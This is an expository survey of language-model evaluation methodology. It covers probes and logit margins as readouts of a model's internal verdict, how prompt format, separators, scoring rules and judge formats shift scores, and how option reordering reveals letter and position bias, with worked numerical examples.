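# Separating a Language Model's Internal Verdict from the Answer Format It Is Asked to Produce

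## What lies between a model's internal verdict and its stated answer?

Developers and researchers often ask large language models to judge, for example, whether a proposed answer to a question is correct or whether a reply is safe to show to a user. The model has to assess the item and put its assessment into a required form, such as Yes or No, a letter, a score or a sentence. The answer it gives can differ from its internal assessment. A model's activations can separate correct answers from incorrect ones even when the word it outputs is wrong, and changing only the required form can alter how often that word is right.

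The *internal verdict* is the model's assessment of an item, as far as an observer can read it from its activations. The *stated answer* is what the model outputs. The *answer format* is the form the instruction requires and the meaning it assigns to each response. Papers use these terms differently. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls the internal assessment the "judgment" and the output the "verdict". Its experiments supply the running example below.

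Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier version of the example in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had a model propose an answer to a question and then asked it for the probability that the answer was true. The format of the questions also affected their results. Their largest models were well calibrated when a question listed lettered options, meaning that options they gave an 80 percent probability were right about 80 percent of the time. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

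### From a prompt to a label token

A prompt might contain a question ("What is the capital of Australia?"), a proposed answer ("Canberra") and the instruction "Is the proposed answer correct? Answer Yes or No."

Software first splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vectors; small current models have around 30 layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as making two additions to the vector at every token position. Attention heads bring in information from that position and the ones before it, and a feed-forward block then transforms the result:

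h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. The vector at one layer and one token position is a *hidden state*.

Each hidden state depends only on the current token and those before it, so the hidden states at "Canberra" can reflect the question and the proposed answer but not an instruction that comes afterwards. The hidden state at the last token of the prompt can draw on the whole prompt, including the request for Yes or No, and the model uses it to produce the first word of its reply.

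To get that word, the model rescales the last layer's hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix with one set of weights for each vocabulary entry. The result is a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to one. A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, and sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. A token that stands for an answer, here "Yes" or "No", is called a *label token*.

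This procedure doesn't restrict the model to its label tokens. "The", "Canberra" and a line break also have logits, and the model can output any of them instead. Evaluators handle this in two ways. In forced-choice evaluation, they compare only the logits of the label tokens. In free-form evaluation, they let the model write, then use a parser, usually a short program that matches text patterns, to look for the answer.

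### One item under four instructions

The instruction can change while the question and the proposed answer stay the same. If the model's internal verdict also stays the same, each instruction determines which answer the model should state.

| Instruction | If the verdict is "correct" | If the verdict is "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the proposed answer correct? Answer Yes or No. | Yes | No |
| Is the proposed answer correct? Answer A for correct or B for incorrect. | A | B |
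| Is the proposed answer correct? Answer No for correct or Yes for incorrect. | No | Yes |
| Is the proposed answer incorrect? Answer Yes or No. | No | Yes |

For Canberra, then, a model with a stable verdict should output Yes, A, No and No. Reversing the meaning of the words and negating the question require the same outputs but are different tasks for the model. The reversal gives "No" a meaning it does not have in ordinary English, while negation changes the question and leaves the words with their usual meaning.

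Real models often depart from this table. Jang and colleagues asked models both "correct?" and "incorrect?" about the same items and compared the answers. Qwen2.5-14B's two answers expressed the same verdict on 90 percent of grade-school arithmetic problems, while Llama-3.1-8B's did so on 22 percent of school science questions. On the other 78 percent, Llama gave the same word in answer to both questions, which amounts to calling a proposed answer both correct and incorrect, or neither. In each of these cases, something went wrong in at least one of the two runs, but the outputs do not show whether the assessment changed with the question or the model mishandled the negation.

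### Probes, readouts and the logit margin

Looking for the verdict inside the model takes a rule for turning a hidden state into a number. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train for this purpose. They run the model on several hundred items with known labels, save the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, and fit a vector of weights w and a constant b. For a new item with hidden state h, a typical linear probe, such as the one that Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) use in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, computes

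probability of "correct" = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers test the probe on items that played no part in the fitting, since a probe with thousands of weights can simply memorise its training set.

A *readout* is any fixed rule that turns a hidden state into a verdict score, including a probe's direction w. Jang and colleagues use a simple one, the difference between the average hidden state of items with correct answers and that of items with incorrect answers. They fit this direction under the ordinary Yes/No instruction and then apply it unchanged under other instructions. More finely tuned probes scored slightly better on the format they were fitted on but worse on the others.

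The model has a readout of its own. The *logit margin* is the difference between the logits of two label tokens:

margin = logit(Yes) − logit(No)

Because each logit is a weighted sum of the final hidden state's components, the margin is one too, with weights u equal to the "Yes" weights minus the "No" weights. Unlike a probe's direction, which is learned from labelled examples, u is fixed by the choice of the two answer words. Under forced choice with greedy decoding, a positive margin produces "Yes" and a negative margin produces "No". The stated answer doesn't show the size of the margin. It is "Yes" for margins of both 2 and 0.1, although the probability of "Yes" is 88 percent in the first case and about 52 percent in the second if only these two tokens count. When an instruction changes what the words mean, the useful quantity is the logit of the token that means "correct" minus the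 logit of the token that means "incorrect".

A margin depends on which answer wordings are used to compute it. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) add up the probability of every accepted wording of an answer before taking the difference, but warn that the result holds only for those wordings and does not measure belief in general.

The same caution applies to "internal verdict", an operational term for what a specified readout recovers at a specified layer and token position. Another readout might recover something else. Whether language models have beliefs is a separate, unresolved question, and a readout can be useful whatever the answer. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) studies the question through models' responses to 16 differently framed prompts about each case, such as whether a patient should have a test for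 kidney disease. A single number inferred for each case predicted the responses of the most capable models well and those of weaker models much less well. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats attributing beliefs to a model as a way to predict its behaviour, and cautions that such beliefs shift with context far more than those of people or animals.

### Scoring a ranking without a threshold

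Accuracy depends on the threshold that separates Yes from No. To test whether a score carries information regardless of that threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1.

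Suppose a model judges four proposed answers under the ordinary Yes/No instruction and produces these invented margins:

| Question and proposed answer | Truth | Logit margin | Stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia: Canberra | correct | 5.0 | Yes |
| Capital of Canada: Ottawa | correct | 4.1 | Yes |
| Capital of Turkey: Istanbul | incorrect | 2.8 | Yes |
| Capital of Brazil: Rio de Janeiro | incorrect | 1.5 | Yes |

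Every margin is positive, so every stated answer is Yes and accuracy is 2 out of 4. The AUROC compares each correct item with each incorrect one, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 pairs. The correct item has the higher margin in all four, since 5.0 and 4.1 are both above 2.8 and 1.5, so the AUROC is 4/4 = 1. If Ottawa and Istanbul swapped margins, one pair would be in the wrong order and the AUROC would be 3/4. The stated answers are identical, so every pair ties, and because a tie counts as half, their AUROC is 0.5. Moving the switching point from 0 to anywhere between 2.8 and 4.1 would make all four answers right.

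As Kadavath and colleagues point out, AUROC measures discrimination and not calibration, so it does not detect miscalibration that a user would notice at once. A value well below 0.5 means that the score does sort the items, but in the reverse of the intended order.

Jang and colleagues report the AUROC of the margin between the two response tokens for each of the four instructions in the running example, averaged over 14 combinations of model and dataset. It was 0.788 for Yes/No, 0.744 for A/B, 0.665 for the negated question, and 0.617 when No meant correct. Readouts they fitted separately for each instruction scored between 0.80 and 0.82. The hidden states therefore still contained much of the information that separates correct from incorrect answers, even when the output margins ranked those answers poorly.

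### Five causes of a wrong stated answer

When a model answers "No" to the Canberra question, the error can arise at several points. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, give real examples of errors at most of these points. They asked small models whether conclusions followed from a set of premises and required a one-word answer, YES or NO. Of the conclusions, 600 were valid and 600 had been made invalid by a single edit.

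- The model formed no verdict. In a second task an ant follows moves on a grid, and the model has to say whether a proposed end position is right. On paths of four to six moves, a model with 0.6 billion parameters had a margin AUROC of 0.538, and a probe reached only 0.581. Such a result shows that a linear probe found almost nothing, which is weaker than showing that nothing was there.
- The model formed a wrong verdict. Zhang and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model write a few lines before saying whether one sum was larger than another. In eight of the 64 runs its yes/no margin settled on the wrong answer, on average 19 tokens before that answer appeared in the text.
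- The model bound the verdict to the wrong symbol. Symbol binding means connecting the chosen content to the letter or word that must stand for it. When Villuri and colleagues asked for B if the premises supported the conclusion and A otherwise, one 4-billion-parameter model had a margin AUROC of 0.03 under one ordering of the options. It sorted the conclusions almost perfectly and attached the letters the wrong way round.
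- The verdict fell on the wrong side of the threshold, as in the table of capitals. The 0.6-billion-parameter model answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions, for an accuracy of exactly 50 percent, while its margins ranked them with an AUROC of 0.887.
- The parser could not read the output. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 free-form responses.

Only the last of these is visible in a single output, and its effect can be large. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, told 36 models to end their responses with "Final answer:" and the answer. On open-ended mathematics problems, Llama-3 70B broke the format more than 60 percent of the time, and parsing failures alone lowered its measured accuracy by 29 percentage points. Evaluators disagree about how to score such responses. *PetriBench* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, counts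 them as wrong, while *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) excludes them from its accuracy figures. The 8-billion-parameter model above scores 84.8 percent if they are counted as wrong and 93.7 percent if they are excluded.

The remaining four causes can all produce the same token. A right answer doesn't establish that the verdict was right either, since a model that always outputs "Yes" is right whenever the correct answer is "Yes", and a wrong verdict attached to the wrong symbol also produces a right answer. Collecting more outputs helps only partly. The 0.6-billion-parameter model in Villuri and colleagues' study answered YES on every trial of both the logic task and the ant task. Despite these identical outputs, a probe separated valid from spoiled conclusions in the logic task with an AUROC of 0.964, but found almost no information about the ant's position on the longer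 paths.

The difference matters for repairing the model. On the logic task, shifting the threshold by one fitted number raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. A shift can't do that on the longer ant paths, because the margins there hardly rank the items, and it can't correct the reversed letters, which need a change of sign. Wong and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in multiple-choice tests, where a wrong letter may come from misunderstanding the question, the format or both. They also find evidence that models choose an option before they attach its letter.

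## How much do scores change with wording, punctuation and scoring rule?

Changes to the text around a benchmark question, such as removing a colon, replacing a comma with a line break, or changing "choose" to "select", have moved measured accuracy by less than a point in some experiments and by more than 70 points in others. Scores move partly because the model answers differently and partly because of the rule that turns its output into a score.

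### Punctuation and separators

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built FormatSpread, a tool to measure the effect. It uses a small grammar of prompt formats that varies field names such as "Passage" and "Answer", the separator after each name, the spacing between fields, the capitalisation and the numbering style of any listed options, without changing the wording. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the team drew ten formats at random, kept the solved examples in the prompt fixed, and measured accuracy under every format. The *spread* is the highest accuracy minus the lowest.

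The median spread in accuracy across prompt formats was 7.5 percentage points, and on LLaMA-2-13B the spread reached 76. In one task, where a model had to sort short passages into four kinds of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 percent. Random guessing among four categories would get 25 percent, so the worse format did more than add random errors. A model that always named one rare category would score close to 4.3 percent.

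Ten formats are a small sample. With 320 formats, the median spread was 17 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, which had a maximum spread of 56 points. A format that favored one model did not necessarily favor another. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points under one format, another format reversed their order by at least two points 14 percent of the time. A classifier given LLaMA-2-7B's final-layer hidden state at the end of the prompt could also identify which of ten formats the model had received, with at least 98 percent accuracy on all 31 tasks examined.

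Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tested newer models and changed only the character that separates one solved example from the next. They tried 30 separators, including the comma, the hash sign and the line break, on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, ARC-Challenge, which uses school science questions, and CommonsenseQA. The spreads, in percentage points, were:

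| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

The benchmark mattered at least as much as the model, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama was no steadier overall than the small one. These scores come from the probabilities the models gave to the options, so no parser could have missed an answer. GPT-4o's spread of 45.6 points on MMLU is harder to interpret because the accuracy figures do not distinguish wrong answers from missed ones. Its interface did not supply the probabilities, so Su and colleagues had it write answers and extracted the letters with a text pattern, after the benchmark's original pattern had failed. Two separators, the question mark and the colon, account for most of the spread. The scores for the other 28 lie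 within 18 points of each other.

Telling the model which character separates the examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on CommonsenseQA from 29.9 to 57.8 percent and Qwen's on MMLU from 49.7 to 63.9 percent, although Qwen's scores with its best and worst separators still differed by 15.7 points. On a task of looking up a key in a list, using a line break instead of a space raised a measure of Llama's attention to the right key by 25 percent. The separator seems to affect how the model processes the examples, before the answer is scored.

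Commercial models from 2025 show smaller effects of the same kind. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how far scores fell under the worst alteration of each type. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 6.5 points to typos and other damage to words, 1.9 to stray characters around the prompt, and 0.4 to paraphrase. GPT-5, at its minimum reasoning setting, lost 9.3, 0.8 and 5.7 points respectively. Llama-3.1-8B lost 21.6 points to stray characters and none to paraphrase. Letting Claude reason in writing before answering raised its accuracy but reduced its average loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

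Romanou and colleagues also separate hard questions from unstable ones. Let Y be 1 when the model answers an item correctly under one version of the prompt and 0 otherwise. Then

variance of Y = variance between items' average scores + average variance within items

An item adds the most to the last term when the model gets it right under half of the versions, and nothing when the model gets it right under all of them. This term made up roughly half of the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds because each prompt ran only once, so any randomness in generation counts as an effect of the prompt.

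Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured how groups of input words jointly affect a model's output. They found that small prompt changes could disrupt these joint effects without changing the answer, so stable output does not guarantee stable processing. Across 50 open models, larger size and instruction tuning reduced the disruption. This does not contradict the 70-billion-parameter Llama's poor performance, because the study measured joint effects rather than accuracy.

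### Four rules for scoring one response

Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, with Sydney as option A and Canberra as option B, and the model writes "Sure! It's Canberra." Four common rules could score this reply as follows.

| Scoring rule | What the rule uses | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| First token | Probabilities of the option letters where the reply begins | A, wrong |
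| Option likelihood | Probability of each option's full text as a continuation | Canberra, right |
| Parsed text | A letter after the words "answer is" | No match, wrong |
| Grader model | The whole reply beside the reference answer | Right |

The first-token rule picks the letter with the highest probability, even if every letter has a low probability because the model was about to write "Sure". The likelihood rule adds up the log probabilities of an option's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Longer options tend to score lower because they add more negative terms, so some evaluators divide the sum by the option's length.

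Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, checked how often a model's first-token choice matches the answer it then writes. They gave six chat models MMLU and 414 survey questions about public issues, and used trained classifiers to identify the option chosen in each written reply. On the survey questions, the two answers differed in 66 percent of cases for Llama-2-7B and 13 percent for Llama-2-70B. On MMLU, Llama-2-7B's two answers differed in 51.4 percent of cases, even though their accuracies were only about six points apart (41.0 percent by text and 34.9 percent by first token).

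Conversational openings, refusals and the instructions caused many of the mismatches. When the prompt showed a sample question ending in "Answer: C", Llama-2-70B's first-token choice was C about 85 percent of the time, while its written answers varied more. Llama-2-7B refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, so it scores zero on them by text, although its letter probabilities may still reflect an assessment that it doesn't state. *Look at the Text* (2024) nevertheless found written answers more robust to prompt changes than first-token choices, except in one model whose two answers already agreed. The logit margin between label tokens has the same problem as the first-token choice when it is measured at a point where the model is about to write something other than a label.

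Parsing free text avoids this problem but makes scores depend on the parser's rules. *ABCD* (2026) reports that the scoring code for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, first searches for "answer is" followed by a letter. If its earlier patterns fail, it takes the last standalone capital from A to J, which may be the pronoun "I". Most models matched the first pattern in over 95 percent of their outputs, but two DeepSeek models did so in only 70 to 80 percent. The multilingual benchmark *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) at first gave zero to any reply without a letter inside answer tags, even a bare "A" when A was correct. Its developers then added a softer rule that accepts such replies.

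*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) shows how far a parser can distort a comparison. The evaluators told models to put the final answer in a LaTeX box. Extraction failed on 98 percent of Gemma-3-4B's Korean replies and 13 percent of its English ones. Because failures counted as wrong, the model could score at most about 2 percent in Korean until the evaluators improved their Korean patterns and rescored the replies. They had a reason for the original rule, since following an instruction in Korean is part of ability in Korean. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) separately reports how much accuracy and the share of readable replies vary across output formats.

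A required format can also make a model worse at solving the problem. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 89.3 and 88.7 percent of hard mathematics problems when they could reason freely, but their scores differed sharply when the output format was constrained.

### How much of the sensitivity is an artifact?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring creates much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier studies attributed to models. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates that varied the wording of the instruction, the style of the option labels and the way of requesting an answer. They scored the results first with conventional rules (option likelihoods for multiple-choice tests and text matching for most open-ended ones), then by having Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each written reply with the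 reference answer.

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under the conventional rule ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the grader, its accuracy averaged 90 percent, with a standard deviation of half a point. The grader also made model rankings more consistent. The rank correlation between two templates is 1 when they put the models in the same order, and its average for the four open-weight models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

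Hua and colleagues checked whether the grader itself produced the stability. A second grader, GPT-4o-mini, gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge, and human annotators mostly agreed with the Gemini grader. The MATH benchmark did not need a grader model, because the conventional rule used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions and gave a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as the grader's.

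This is strong evidence that many published spreads overstate how much a model's written answers change. For multiple choice, though, "rigid matching" doesn't quite explain the problem, because the conventional rule scored the option probabilities instead of the written replies. Those probabilities did change with the template, but they predicted the written answers poorly. Wang and colleagues had found the same mismatch in older models.

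Individual questions also remain sensitive to the template. Annotators marked the replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 86 percent of the ARC-Challenge questions, 73 percent of questions overall, and 52 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Gemma-2's average on ARC-Challenge hardly moved even though about one question in seven changed between right and wrong, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The models decoded greedily, so random sampling does not explain these changes. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found a similar pattern in four models, where the interaction between a phrasing and the particular example accounted for 54 percent of per-example variability on average. A stable average therefore gives little assurance about the model's verdict on a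 single question.

Hua and colleagues also did not vary the separators between solved examples, so their result does not contradict the findings of Su and colleagues. It is consistent with the small effects of paraphrase that Romanou and colleagues measured in most of their models. Graders can also accept wrong answers, which makes templates look more alike than they are. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) went back to extracting option letters after a human check showed that its grader gave too much credit to multiple-choice answers.

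### Labels, ratings and comparisons from LLM judges

A grader is itself a language model that receives an instruction and returns a label, and researchers use such *LLM judges* for much more than matching answers to a key. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured how steady these labels are. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two instructions that differed only in wording. One asked, for example, whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate", and both required YES or NO. Each judge also received the same instruction twice, which allowed the team to subtract its ordinary inconsistency:

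effect of rewording = agreement across two wordings − agreement across two identical requests

Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, gave the same coherence rating on 79.2 percent of items after rewording and on 99.8 percent after repetition, an effect of −0.206. The averages below exclude judges that were less than 90 percent self-consistent on a task, because agreement that is already low cannot fall much further.

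| Task | Response | Effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | −0.181 |
| Check a statement's accuracy | Yes or No | −0.057 |
| Pick the better response | A or B | −0.045 |
| Pick the more relevant passage | A or B | −0.034 |

Much of the loss on coherence comes from the number of available answers. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the effect shrank from −0.181 to −0.074, close to the effect on the Yes/No task. The effects on the two A/B tasks are less certain. When the analysis treated models from the same developer as related, only the coherence and accuracy effects were clearly larger than 0.02, the smallest effect the team considered important. The study included no OpenAI models, and nobody independently confirmed that the paired instructions ask for exactly the same judgement.

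Setting the temperature to zero makes a judge's answers repeatable, but it can make the wording matter more. Temperature divides the logits before sampling, so low values push the model towards its most probable answer. Suppose two wordings give a judge logit margins of +0.5 and −0.5 for the same candidate. At temperature 1, the judge picks that candidate 62 percent of the time under the first wording and 38 percent under the second. At temperature 0.1, it does so over 99 percent and under 1 percent of the time. Repeated calls with the same wording now almost always agree, but changing the wording almost always reverses the result.

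Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, use a model of this kind to explain what they observed in Qwen3.6-27B. As temperature fell from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical calls disagreed dropped from 35 percent to below 1 percent, while the estimated effect of wording rose nearly fivefold. A simpler estimate that did not correct for random variation between calls showed no change. They also combined four votes per item, with each candidate shown first in two of them. Breaking two-to-two ties by coin toss instead of abstaining shifted the estimated effect of temperature on accuracy by 9.8 percentage points.

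The answer format also limits how many distinctions a judge can express. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score the same 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts in five ways: an ACCEPT or REJECT label, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a comparison with a fixed reference response, and comparisons between every pair of responses to a prompt. The ranges for the three single-response formats show that a coarse scale captures fewer distinctions.

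| Format | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Effective number of levels | Top choice matches the GPT-4 reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 77–78% | 1.7–2.0 | 48–51% |
| 1 to 5 | 60–66% | 3.3–4.2 | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 40–47% | 7.0–9.9 | 54–62% |

The effective number of levels is one divided by the probability that two random responses receive the same score. The finest scale has far fewer than 101 effective levels because the judges mostly chose multiples of five. The format explained 97 percent of the variation in how often scores tied, and the choice of judge explained 0.4 percent. Part of the format's effect is unavoidable, since a two-way label must produce many ties. Under the accept/reject format, a developer who keeps the best response to each prompt would choose at random among tied responses for more than three-quarters of prompts.

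The measure of agreement can hide this problem. Suppose the reference ranks three responses a, b, c, and the judge accepts only a and b. Kendall's τ-b, a rank correlation that adjusts for ties, is about 0.82, but choosing at random between the accepted responses picks the best one only half the time. The accept/reject format had the highest τ-b for two of the three judges. Comparing responses avoids some ties, but it made the judges sensitive to which response was shown first.

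Gondara and colleagues then used one judge's scores to select training data and trained 66 small models. Training on selected data beat training on random data, but the experiment found no reliable ordering among the formats. It could have missed moderate differences, because its confidence intervals exclude only gaps in win rate larger than about 6 to 11 points, depending on the evaluating judge. The tied scores also depend on greedy decoding. A score based on the probability of each label could separate responses that receive the same label.

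## What happens when answer options are reordered or relabelled?

An evaluator can reorder the options of a multiple-choice question, or give them different letters, without changing their text. The correct option stays the same, but language models often choose a different option than before. The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the chosen content changes with the order. A model that outputs "A" every time has a flip rate of 100 percent, because A stands for a different option in each order.

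Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, used the answer key to find the most and least favourable order for each question. GPT-4 scored 57 percent on abstract algebra in the original order, 27 percent with the worst orders and 80 percent with the best. On CommonsenseQA, its score ranged from 71.7 to 94.6 percent. These figures show the limits of how much reordering can change a score, rather than the typical error, because no evaluator would choose orders this way.

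Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that reordering the options changes a model's answer when the model is uncertain between two or three of them and their placement determines which one it picks. When they asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models output "yes" for over 94 percent of the order-sensitive questions.

### A preference for a position or for a letter

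Option A usually comes first, so a preference for the first position and a preference for the letter A produce the same answers. Several teams tried to distinguish the two preferences.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1 percent on MMLU with the options in their published order, 68.2 percent when every correct answer was at A, and 41.2 percent when every correct answer was at D. They also computed accuracy separately for questions with the correct answer at A, at B and so on, and took the standard deviation of these figures. It would be close to zero for a model with no preference for any letter or position. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, it was 5.5 points.

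Zheng and colleagues then assigned the letters at random, so that B might label the first option or the last. If the model had preferred only certain positions, its choices would now have been spread across the letters and the bias measure would have fallen, but it barely changed, at 5.1. Removing the letters and having GPT-3.5 write out its chosen option lowered it to 1.0. They concluded that a preference for particular letters was a main cause of the bias, and that position also had an effect, though an irregular one. Some models, including LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B, remained strongly biased without letters. For the open models, removing the letters also meant scoring each option by its likelihood, so the layout and the scoring rule changed together.

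Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (*When Benchmarks are Targets*, 2024) ran a version of the shuffling test on 11 models and found it inconclusive because its effect varied widely between models. They also replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, such as "§" and a Cyrillic letter. Accuracy fell in every model, and most models favoured particular symbols more strongly than they had favoured particular letters. Even related models had different preferences. Llama-2-7B scored highest on MMLU when every correct answer was at A (66.4 percent), while its chat version scored highest when every correct answer was at B (69.4 percent). Small format changes like these moved models by up to eight places in a ranking of 11.

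*Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of letters and order separately. The letter test kept the options in place and reversed the letters, so that D labelled the first option. The order test reversed the list but let each option keep its letter. In 17 of 18 comparisons, three commercial models changed their answers more often in the order test than in the letter test. Gemini Pro, for example, changed 5.7 percent of its answers on ARC-Challenge in the letter test and 15.7 percent in the order test. The Llama-2 models showed no consistent pattern.

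For GPT-3.5, Zheng and colleagues found that letters mattered most, while Wei and colleagues found that order did. Both results can hold, though they seem opposite, because the studies measured different things. Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer, while Zheng and colleagues used a measure that rises only when the errors favour particular letters. If reordering changes many answers but spreads them evenly across all letters, Wei and colleagues' count is high and Zheng and colleagues' measure stays near zero.

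### Estimating the letter prior and dividing it out

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction, PriDe, which needs the model's option probabilities but no answer key. It treats each letter's probability as the product of two parts:

probability of a letter ∝ prior for the letter × probability of the content it labels

Suppose a model has to choose between Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia and gives these invented probabilities:

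| Order | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A is Canberra, B is Sydney | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A is Sydney, B is Canberra | 0.50 | 0.50 |

PriDe then works in four steps.

1. Present a small sample of the questions, about 5 percent, in every rotation of their options, so that each option appears once at each letter.
2. For each sampled question, take the geometric mean of each letter's probability over the rotations. Here A gets √(0.90 × 0.50) = 0.67 and B gets √(0.10 × 0.50) = 0.22. Both letters have labelled both cities once, so the cities contribute the same factor to each mean. Scaling the means to sum to one removes that factor and leaves a prior of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.
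3. Average the priors over the sampled questions.
4. Present every other question once, divide each letter's probability by that letter's average prior, and choose the option with the largest result.

If the average prior matches this question's own prior, dividing by it in the first order gives 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2 for Canberra and 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4 for Sydney. The second order gives 2.0 for Canberra and 0.67 for Sydney. When each pair is scaled to sum to one, Canberra gets 0.75 in both orders, so the second order no longer gives a tie. On a logarithmic scale, the division subtracts a constant from each letter's score, which is similar to shifting the threshold for Yes/No answers.

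PriDe assumes that reordering does not change the content probabilities and that one average prior applies to every question. Its "letter prior" also includes any preference for a position, because A always comes first in the rotated lists. PriDe therefore corrects for letter and position preferences together, without separating them.

### How often answers change and where they land

A model's letter counts over a whole benchmark combine questions where it sticks with the same option after reordering and questions where it switches. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) separates the two exactly by presenting each question in four rotations, so that every option appears once at each letter from A to D. A model that sticks with one option, right or wrong, then outputs each letter once for that question. Only questions where the model switches options can make the letter counts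 uneven.

Let F be the flip rate, g(r) the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on letter r, and f(r) the share of all answers that fall on letter r. The stable questions spread evenly over four letters, so

f(r) = (1 − F) × 1/4 + F × g(r)

Subtracting 1/4 from both sides gives

f(r) − 1/4 = F × (g(r) − 1/4)

Each letter's distance from an even share is F times its distance among the flipping questions alone. The standard deviation (SD) over the letters scales in the same way:

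SD(f) = F × SD(g)

SD(g) is the *positional skew*. Like the flip rate, it needs no answer key. The two invented models below have the same spread of letter choices for different reasons.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Flipping answers at A / B / C / D | 0.40 / 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.85 / 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.05 |
| Positional skew | 0.0866 | 0.3464 |
| Flip rate × skew | 0.0173 | 0.0173 |

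For Model X, the differences from 0.25 are 0.15 once and −0.05 three times. Their mean square is (0.0225 + 3 × 0.0025) / 4 = 0.0075, and its square root is 0.0866. For Model Y, the differences are 0.60 once and −0.20 three times, so the mean square is 0.12 and the root is 0.3464. Both models output A 28 percent of the time and each other letter 24 percent of the time, so even the full letter counts can't distinguish them.

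A stable question is scored the same in every rotation, so a model's accuracy can differ between two rotations by at most its flip rate. The maximum difference is 20 percentage points for Model X and 5 for Model Y.

The identity holds for every possible set of answers only if each option appears equally often in each position. It is pure arithmetic, so it does not explain why a model flips. One question in the study suggests that a model may flip when it gives the right answer substantial probability but the order of the options decides its choice. Asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, Phi-3-mini answered A in all four rotations, so it was right only when "heat" was at A. In the other three rotations, "heat" received 44, 44 and 32 percent of the probability, and the option at A received the rest.

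Ok and colleagues measured both factors in 41 open models (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. Qwen2.5-72B on a test of physical common sense and Llama-3.2-3B on a test of logical reasoning had almost the same spread of letters, but it came from opposite combinations of the two factors, much like the invented pair.

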